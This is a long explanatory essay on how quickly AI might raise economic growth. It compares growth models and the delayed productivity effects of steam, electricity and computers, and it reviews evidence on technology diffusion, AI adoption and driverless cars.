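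The models also differ in how they represent research. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that covers everything from farming to chip design. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that such a model can't represent AI that specifically improves AI. This matters because better AI software can run on existing chips, so an improved model could do more research the next day. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the feedback loop has to pass through the output of the whole economy and its research budget. Coey adds that firms would direct research at the tasks that held them back most, whereas new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model raise the productivity of all tasks in a fixed pattern.

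The largest difference is probably in how software improvements affect everything else. If machines supply 5 percent of the economy's inputs and become a million times more productive, output doubles when σ is 1, since 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. When σ is 0.3, output rises by at most 2.2 percent. While people still do most tasks, output can therefore become infinite only if abundant tasks can make up for scarce ones, which requires a σ of at least 1, or if new ideas make people more and more productive at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti assume a low σ and very slow improvement in people's own work.

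Available estimates of σ mostly favour the lower values, at least for very large changes. Software research could therefore accelerate explosively within a few years while growth in most of the economy still had to wait for machines that can build, farm and nurse. The six-year result is better evidence about how fast research could speed itself up than about how fast an economy could produce more physical goods.

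In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement among the experts they surveyed came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

### Physical capital in other growth models

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, traces how spending on computing power leads to better AI, automated tasks and higher output. It includes adjustment costs for investment, so building twice as much in a year costs more than twice as much. This assumption is reasonable because a rush to build data centres drives up the price of transformers and electricians' wages, and new crews make more mistakes. Investors in such a model spread construction over several years even when they expect very high returns, which slows the feedback loop without stopping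 it.

Growth depends even more directly on equipment in Restrepo's (2025) model of the long run after AGI, presented in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay at a fixed level without holding back the rest. AGI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and from then on output grows at the same rate as the economy's computing power.

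This rate could still be high. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. An economy growing this fast would almost reach the threshold for explosive growth. But much of that increase came from chips that did more calculations for the same money, and houses and meals have not become cheaper in the same way. Restrepo accounts for physical work by treating "compute" as a bundle of computing and energy, and assumes that AI can control whatever machines the work requires. If power plants or robots are the slowest part of the bundle to expand, the economy can grow only as fast as they do.

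Restrepo also models the use of AGI in science and finds steady exponential growth, with no singularity. This result follows largely from the assumption that computing power grows at a rate set outside the model, so a richer economy can't invest more to build data centres faster.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model output as depending on K, which covers all machines including computers and robots, and S, the cognitive input from people and AI. The elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is below 1, so even if AI makes S enormous, output can't pass a ceiling proportional to K. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as K. They conclude that once AI can do every essential task, physical capital becomes the main bottleneck and its owners' share of income rises towards 100 percent. They also expect that a shortage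 of robots could temporarily help manual workers relative to office workers.

These conclusions follow from the assumption that σ is below 1, which Growiec and colleagues do not test. The framework therefore shows what happens if thinking can't replace machines, but it isn't independent evidence that equipment will limit growth. The assumption is easy to accept for a steelworks, but less obvious for an industry where better planning could get far more output from the same plant.

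### Does the past pace of automation still apply?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti object that their first simulation assumes AI will automate work at the same pace as earlier technologies such as tractors and spreadsheets. According to Bayesian Investor, earlier machines each did a narrow job, while AI systems now transfer what they learn from one task to another. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. Coey argues that AI could also help scientists combine earlier results and choose better experiments, which would change the parameters λ and φ that the model holds fixed.

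Evidence from software supports the objection. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete, mostly in software, doubles every seven months. Bayesian Investor extends the trend to physical work and expects robots to match a typical worker around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti write that some work seems likely to need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. Nobody has yet shown that progress in software predicts progress on jobs like these.

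Economists reply that earlier technologies also looked like breaks with the past. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, notes that US growth stayed at about 2 percent a year despite electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Many of these inventions also automated part of research through better instruments and tools. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Growth might have slowed without such inventions, in which case AI could be the next one needed to keep it at 2 percent.

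This record is good evidence against expecting any single powerful technology to raise growth. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do every task, because people remained essential under all the earlier technologies. Jones accepts that growth could accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, and the faster simulation already assumes a sharp break with the past. The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. In the May slides, Jones argues that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but that this may take 30 years instead of five. One example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a US military desert race in 2005.

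Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, a separate input that could grow much faster than the human workforce. But in the equation, the number of digital workers still depends on investment in AI, so somebody has to build the computers they run on. Bayesian Investor likewise expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, even with capable robots. These would mostly be shortages of things such as energy, with human labour no longer the main constraint.

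## Why did steam, electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly often point to steam, electricity and computers. All three are general-purpose technologies, meaning most of the economy came to use them and they prompted further inventions. Yet their largest measured effects on productivity began about 80 years after James Watt's steam engine, 40 years after the first power stations and 25 years after the microprocessor. If the causes of those delays also apply to AI, even a very capable system could take decades to raise output much.

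### Steam

Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but sixty years later Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) sums two effects to estimate how much steam added to the growth of output per worker.

Steam contributed to productivity growth through capital deepening and cheaper power. The contribution from capital deepening equals the growth of steam power per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, but the engines' share of income was only 0.1 percent, so capital deepening added just 0.004 percentage points a year. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. For the 9.7 million horsepower in use at the end of that period, the saving was £38 million, or 1.8 percent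 of GDP, which is about 0.05 percentage points a year over 40 years. Crafts made similar calculations for railways, which at first depended entirely on steam.

| Points added to yearly growth of British output per worker | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
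| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15 percent a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam accounted for roughly a quarter of that growth. Most of steam's contribution came from railways, and before 1850 nearly all of the railways' contribution came from the amount of new track and rolling stock. By 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30 percent of a year's GDP.

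Stationary steam engines spread slowly because they were expensive to run. Newcomen engines, which preceded Watt's, burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. (Crafts prints "per year", but only an hourly figure makes sense.) Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13.4 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

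Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, used high-pressure steam early in the nineteenth century. Textile mills could not use it economically until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s, and scientists could not explain why high pressure saved fuel until the theory of heat advanced after 1850. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

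Crafts's method leaves out steam's indirect benefits to firms. After 1850, engines that delivered power more smoothly helped factories grow larger and cluster together, and steamships made trade cheaper. Counting these benefits would raise steam's contribution, but mostly in the later decades, so the delay would look just as long. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else.

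### Electricity

In a typical steam-driven factory, a single engine turned steel or iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The whole network turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

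*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories moved away from using a central steam engine to drive machines through shafts and belts. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

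In the 1890s, some factories began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors that turned about a mile of shafting. Workers could stop one group of machines while the others ran, and factories typically saved 20 to 25 percent of their coal. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

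The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. But managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less carrying. They could also run cranes where the belts had been, light the room properly, and extend the building without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

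By 1904 most engineers believed unit drive would eventually take over for nearly all large tools. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used it, but Devine infers from engineering debates, machine designs and the electricity supply that it became the most common system only in the 1920s. The table combines Devine's figures for electric motors with US manufacturing productivity, indexed to 100 in 1899.

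| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 percent | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53 percent | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78 percent | 220 | 107 |

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

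The surge required little additional capital. According to the data Devine uses, manufacturing output rose by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929, while the capital stock grew by only 8 percent and hours worked fell by 5 percent. These capital figures subtract wear, so they would not change if a new factory replaced a worn-out one of equal value, but firms still had to build the new plants. Physical deployment can therefore limit growth when the economy needs a different kind of capital, even if it needs hardly any more in total.

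Electricity can't account for the whole surge. If every factory had switched to unit drive during the 1920s and raised its output by 30 percent, TFP would have grown by about 2.7 percent a year, a little under half the actual rate. David and Wright also credit the end of mass immigration from Europe. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and firms responded by hiring more selectively and keeping their workers longer. Ford's assembly-line methods also spread during the 1920s.

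Evidence from individual factories suggests that electricity had a separate effect on productivity. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, found that among North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. Because all of them were in the same state, changes in the national labour market are less likely to explain the difference. But better-run firms may have electrified sooner, so the comparison could overstate the benefit.

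### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts that the economic historian Paul David responded in 1990 by comparing the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. The comparison suggested that Solow had looked too early. Edison's first generating stations were about 20 years old in 1900, when only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and the first microprocessors were about the same age in 1990.

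US productivity growth accelerated in the mid-1990s. Crafts reports estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that separate the contribution of information and communications technology (ICT), which covers computers, software and telecoms equipment.

| Points per year, US business outside farming | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
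| From more ICT capital per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From greater efficiency in producing ICT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| ICT's total contribution | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |

ICT accounts for the entire acceleration after 1995, since its contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points and total growth rose by 0.89. Well over half of the increase came from firms installing more equipment and software.

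The table also makes the paradox less puzzling, because it shows that ICT already supplied half of productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. Growth was slow because the rest of the economy contributed so little. ICT's contribution of 0.68 points was well above steam's peak of 0.38. US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which slightly exaggerates the gap, but Crafts estimates that this adds less than 0.2 points. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001), an earlier comparison of steam, electricity and ICT, also concluded that ICT's contribution was relatively large before 1995. Crafts suggests the true paradox may be that people expected so much of computers.

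The acceleration ended in about 2004, so a general-purpose technology can raise growth for as little as a decade or so, even after a long wait. Syverson (2022) reported in *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity growth slowed after that in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.2 percent between 2005 and 2021. By contrast, David and Wright think the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

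Jones attributes the modest effect of computers to weak links. A computer can invert a matrix, a common step in scientific calculations, very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be an illusion created by how statisticians measure output. A firm that buys computers also spends money on training staff, redesigning jobs and rewriting procedures. This spending creates intangible capital, which official statistics partly miss. Statisticians record the computers as investment, but they often treat the hours staff spend on the redesign as a cost that produces nothing.

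*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how investment in intangible capital distorts measured productivity. While firms build this capital, measured productivity growth is too low because statisticians don't count the capital as output. Later, the capital helps produce goods that statisticians do count. Since they never recorded the capital, they mistake its contribution for higher productivity, and measured growth is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

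For example, suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around a new computer system. The firm gives up ten units of output a year, so the redesign, valued at cost, leaves it with 20 units of intangible capital. If this capital then yields 20 percent a year, the same as an ordinary machine of equal value, it adds four units to annual output.

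| Year | Workers making goods | Goods produced | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 104 | 104 | 100 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the second year and jumps by almost 16 percent in the fourth. True productivity never changes, because the firm's extra output is exactly what this much capital would normally produce. If the new system were better than an ordinary investment, true productivity would rise.

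In the published study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to US data. After adjusting for intangible capital related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official measures showed. This is a large correction to the level of productivity, but the gap built up over many years. The gap could explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 only if it had widened faster after that date than before.

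The J-curve also doesn't remove the real delay. In the example, the firm's customers get 10 percent fewer goods for two years and see no benefit until the fourth year.

### Which delays could AI shorten?

Three cases are too few to predict how long AI will take. The length of each delay also depends on the starting point. The acceleration of the 1990s came about 25 years after the microprocessor but about 50 years after the first electronic computers of the 1940s. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, stresses that the path from one technology to the next depends on circumstances and earlier choices, so a later technology need not take the 40 years that electricity did. The causes of the delays are a better guide than their lengths. Early versions worked poorly, firms had to reorganise, complementary equipment and skills were missing, and the old equipment was still usable.

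Poor early engines held steam back the most. AGI would by definition already be capable at cognitive work, but early robots could still be poor. Better theory might have brought high-pressure steam forward by decades, and AI could supply theory quickly. But engineers also had to learn to build boilers that could withstand the pressure. A new robot hand likewise needs thousands of hours of use before anyone knows how long it lasts.

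AI could do much more to speed up reorganisation. The redesign in the example took 20 years of human work, nearly all of it cognitive. If AI did this work, all 100 employees could keep making goods, and the firm might start using the new system within months. Steam engines and electric motors could not plan their own use, and computers could do so only in narrow ways, so the earlier cases can't be used to estimate how much time this would save. Reorganisation would still take some time, because managers have to approve the plan, employees have to learn their new jobs, and a hospital or a chemical plant has to test a new procedure before relying on it.

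Firms could also gain from AI before they reorganise anything. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big motor saved only on power, which was a small part of their costs. A firm that gives an office job to an AI system saves a salary, and most firms spend much more on labour than on power. Replacing a worker could therefore be worth far more than replacing a steam engine was, as long as the AI can do the whole job. If it can do only part of the job, the firm has to reorganise the work around it, as factories did with electric motors.

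AI would shorten some of the delays caused by missing complements but not others. Unit drive needed people who knew how to design a factory around it, and David wrote that building up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers" took time. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company tried to get around the shortage by lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering for free. AI would largely remove this kind of shortage, because a firm can run as many copies of a trained system as its computers allow.

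Unit drive also needed different machine tools. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to it, and one engineer complained that the tools needed a complete redesign. AI could produce such designs quickly, but toolmakers would still have to manufacture and sell the new machines. Cheap electricity took even longer. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but ten years later they bought the power for 57 percent of it from utilities. That change required large central power stations and long transmission lines. According to David and Wright, it also required political changes that largely freed the utilities from regulation by individual towns. An AI that redesigns work would not by itself provide the power stations, the transmission lines or the political changes.

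Old equipment that still works may be the hardest cause to remove, because it can make waiting more profitable than replacing it. The money already spent on an old factory is gone either way, so its owner compares only its running costs with the full cost of a new one. Suppose the old factory makes a part for $80 in wages, power and materials. A new factory would need only $65 for these, plus $25 per part to pay for the building and machines, for a total of $90. A company with no factory would choose the new design, but the existing owner would keep the old plant until it wore out.

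David blamed the slow electrification of American factories largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Devine notes that utilities found it easier to sell power to firms that were building new plants than to firms with their own generators.

This problem hardly arises for most office work, because AI can do it with the equipment that offices already have. In factories, a better layout would lead owners to replace a plant early only if it lowered the full cost of a new one below $80. Some owners could avoid that choice by installing robots that fit into existing buildings, but they might miss the larger gains of a new design, as factories that installed the first electric motors did. If AI made new factories so cheap that every owner wanted one at once, the delay would instead depend on how fast the construction and machinery industries could supply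 them.

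## Do technologies spread faster now, and is AI spreading faster still?

New technologies now reach most countries much sooner than steam or electricity did, but people still take many years to start using them heavily. AI has followed the same pattern so far. Huge numbers of people tried it within two years, but the share of working hours spent using it stayed small.

### The S-shaped curve

When economists plot the share of possible users who have adopted a technology, the line usually looks like a stretched S. It climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic function:

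Y = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Y is the share of users at time t, and K is the ceiling that the share approaches. The parameter b sets how fast the share rises, and a sets how early the rise begins. The share grows at a rate of b × Y × (1 − Y/K), so growth is slow at the start, when Y is small, and slow at the end, when Y is close to K. The rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, or almost nine years at b = 0.5.

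Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, describe two kinds of explanation for this shape. In one, people learn from existing users, so adoption spreads like an infection. In the other, potential users differ, and each adopts the technology when it becomes worthwhile for them. Both can produce the same curve, so the curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

In the classic study, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn across US states and smaller farming districts. Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing genetically different plants. The curves summarized the differences between places with three numbers for when adoption started, how fast it spread and its ceiling. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches attributed all three mainly to profit.

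Parts of Iowa planted 10 percent of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did so only after 1948. The South lagged partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas that grew the most corn. Hardly any good hybrids for the South existed until the mid-1940s.

Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more from it. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more almost everywhere, but that meant 8 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that produced 50, and only 3 or 4 on land that produced 20. A big gain is also easier to notice when harvests vary from year to year. Farmers wanted to see the gain for themselves, and hardly any planted only hybrid seed the first time they tried it. The share of corn planted with hybrid seed levelled off at nearly 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt,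 but at only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where the seed often didn't pay for itself.

Griliches later admitted he was unhappy with a formula in which time seems to drive adoption. An alternative version made the speed of adoption depend directly on profitability, which rose as the seed improved and became cheaper. This version is more useful for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

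### Were farmers too slow to buy tractors?

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Economists long thought farmers had been slow to adopt tractors, because a mid-sized tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when sales rose rapidly. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one.

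In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers adopted tractors at about the right pace. In their model, farmers can rent tractors, horses and land freely, and each year they choose the most profitable mix. When the model uses the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the number of tractors rises much as it really did.

Tractors spread slowly partly because early models were poor. A tractor built in 1910 did far less work than one built in 1960. Horses also needed more labour than tractors, but they remained competitive while wages were low. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. In the model, there would have been about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, and even fewer if tractor quality had instead stayed at its 1910 level.

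Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's parameters to match conditions in 1910 and 1960, so its accuracy in those two years is weak evidence that the model is right. Its fit in the years between is better evidence, as is its rough match to farm employment and land prices. But the model takes the tractor's improvement as given, so we can't use it to judge whether manufacturers could have built better tractors sooner.

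If the same logic applies to AI, falling prices should make it spread quickly. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026). The price of a tractor, adjusted for quality, barely changed after the mid-1920s. But if AI lowered office workers' pay, keeping them would become cheaper, which could slow its spread, just as low wages kept horses in use during the early 1930s.

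### How long technologies take to reach other countries

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Direct records of first use are rare, so Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred the lags from how use grew afterwards. Use tends to grow fastest soon after a technology arrives, so a country where the number of ships or telephones is still climbing steeply probably started later than one where growth has slowed. Comin and Hobijn date the invention of steam and motor ships to 1788, and they estimate that use began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

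They applied it to 15 technologies in 166 countries, with data from 1820 to 2003. The average lag was 47 years in this draft and 45 years in the published version (Comin and Hobijn 2010). In the draft, lags were on average 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

The lags for the newest technologies are probably too short, though. Comin and Hobijn needed more than ten years of data for each case, so their sample excludes the slowest adopters, such as a country that first got the internet in 2000. This problem is much smaller for nineteenth-century technologies, so the long decline in lags looks real.

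*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. It also estimated how intensively each country used a technology once it had arrived, adjusting for the country's income. The last column below compares the average country with a group of 17 rich countries, mostly in western Europe and North America.

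| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use, relative to the rich group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83 percent |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75 percent |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48 percent |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 percent |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 percent |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 percent |

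Poorer countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but falling behind in how much they use them. For each year later that a technology was invented, the delay between invention and adoption shrank by about 1.1 percent in poorer countries and 0.8 percent in rich ones, while intensity of use in poorer countries fell by about 0.5 percent. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends explain three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000. During the twentieth century, nearly all of the effect came from intensity of use.

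Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic curve no longer fits once the data include how much each adopter uses a technology. The number of telephone calls, for example, can keep growing after every household has a telephone.

More recent data show a large difference between digital technologies and energy equipment. Fink and colleagues estimate average lags of 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 years for 4G, but 23 years for wind power, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Part of this difference comes from the choice of starting date. They date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, but solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell that was far too expensive to compete.

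They also find that poorer countries now use mobile networks about as intensively as rich ones, which would reverse the old pattern. But they measure use of these networks by counting the people who live within range of a signal, many of whom may lack a suitable phone or be unable to afford the data.

### How much do people use AI?

The same problem affects statistics about AI use. A person who "uses AI" may have tried a chatbot once, rely on one every day, or work for a firm that has reorganised its production around AI. American factories got their big gains from electricity only after they reorganised production around it.

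In August 2024, about 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images and software. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent three years after their first mass-market model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against reading too much into these figures, because computers were expensive while chatbots are cheap or free. Most people also used AI rarely, so it played a part in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Dividing that gain by the share of hours implies a gain of about 25 percent in the hours when people used AI, so the overall effect was small mainly because those hours were few.

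Some professions have adopted AI much more widely. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In another survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. This last figure is more informative about output than the other two, because it measures how often people use AI.

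By August 2026, AI had also begun to replace help from other people. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. This is better evidence of a change in production than the share who have tried a chatbot. But a worker who gave AI one small task counts the same as one who gave it most of the job.

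Software firms have probably reorganised the most around AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that AI wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Programmers can test a change within minutes and undo it if it fails, which is harder in most other industries.

We can roughly calculate how fast AI would have to spread to fit the growth scenarios that Korinek and colleagues drew up for 2030. The share of all work done with AI is the share of work AI can affect times the share of that work in which people use it. We assume that this product was 2 percent, the middle of the estimated range, in August 2024 and that it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent.

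| Scenario | Share of work done with AI at the start of 2030 | Implied time to go from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4 percent | 33 years |
| Substantial | 12 percent | 12 years |
| Extreme | 30 percent | 8 years |

Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 21 innovations in which the same rise took 15 years on average, and another of 265 innovations in which it usually took between 15 and 30 years. It took 25 years for diesel locomotives, 54 for steam locomotives, and between 4 and 12 for hybrid corn, depending on the area. The substantial scenario therefore requires AI to spread somewhat faster than a typical innovation, and the extreme one requires it to spread about as fast as hybrid corn. The result is sensitive to the starting point, since the substantial scenario implies 7 years if the 2024 figure is 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent, and 18 years if it is 3.5 percent. Hybrid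 corn needed no new machinery and only a small change in how farmers worked, so it would be remarkable for AI to match its speed across a whole economy.

### The case for slow diffusion, and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve very quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to change how they work. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and faster invention does little to speed up the other two.

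Their main evidence comes from uses in which mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 applications that predict what individual people will do or what will happen to them, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to test. For example, the medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly identifying patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

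Regulators deliberately delay AI adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should. Even where safety matters less, adoption can be slow because much of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads. AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital took months to buy and install a sepsis tool, but doctors started using ChatGPT themselves, often without asking anyone. A general system that understands ordinary language fits into existing work much as a newly hired assistant does, so it needs far less preparation than older software.

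This is a good answer to the claim that professionals will refuse to use AI, but a weaker answer to the claim about output. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may make fewer mistakes but still sees each patient in person. To treat many more patients with the same staff, the hospital would have to let AI make some decisions by itself, and the cautious institutions still decide whether to allow that.

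The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects that the slowness of institutions is not evidence about AI itself. That is a fair point about what kind of technology AI is, but output depends on institutions too. The post also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

A stronger objection is that AI can be copied and could install itself. Hybrid corn reached Alabama late because breeders had to adapt it to local conditions. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could adapt to each firm by reading its records, questioning its staff and connecting to its software. If one agent solved a problem, every other copy could have the solution the next day. Past adoption lags may therefore be a poor guide for work done entirely on computers.

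But copying has limits. Firms may refuse to let an AI company pass on what its system learned from their data. Every copy also needs hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. And some evidence takes time to collect no matter how many copies there are. For example, a regulator that wants to know how patients are doing a year after treatment has to wait at least a year.

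The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but expects AI to help overcome them. Its forecast depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show that AI can spread slowly when it has to act in the physical world and its mistakes can kill. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached half a million rides a week 21 years after the 2005 desert race for driverless cars.

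Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any person. Driverless cars also improved through practice, but developers could put more of them on the road only as each version proved safe enough. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a future AI that learned as efficiently as people do would not need two decades. That may well be true of learning to drive, but proving that a car is safe takes a great many miles of driving, because serious crashes are rare.

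Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. By the company's own comparison, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. But Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total is less than a ten-thousandth of one year's traffic.

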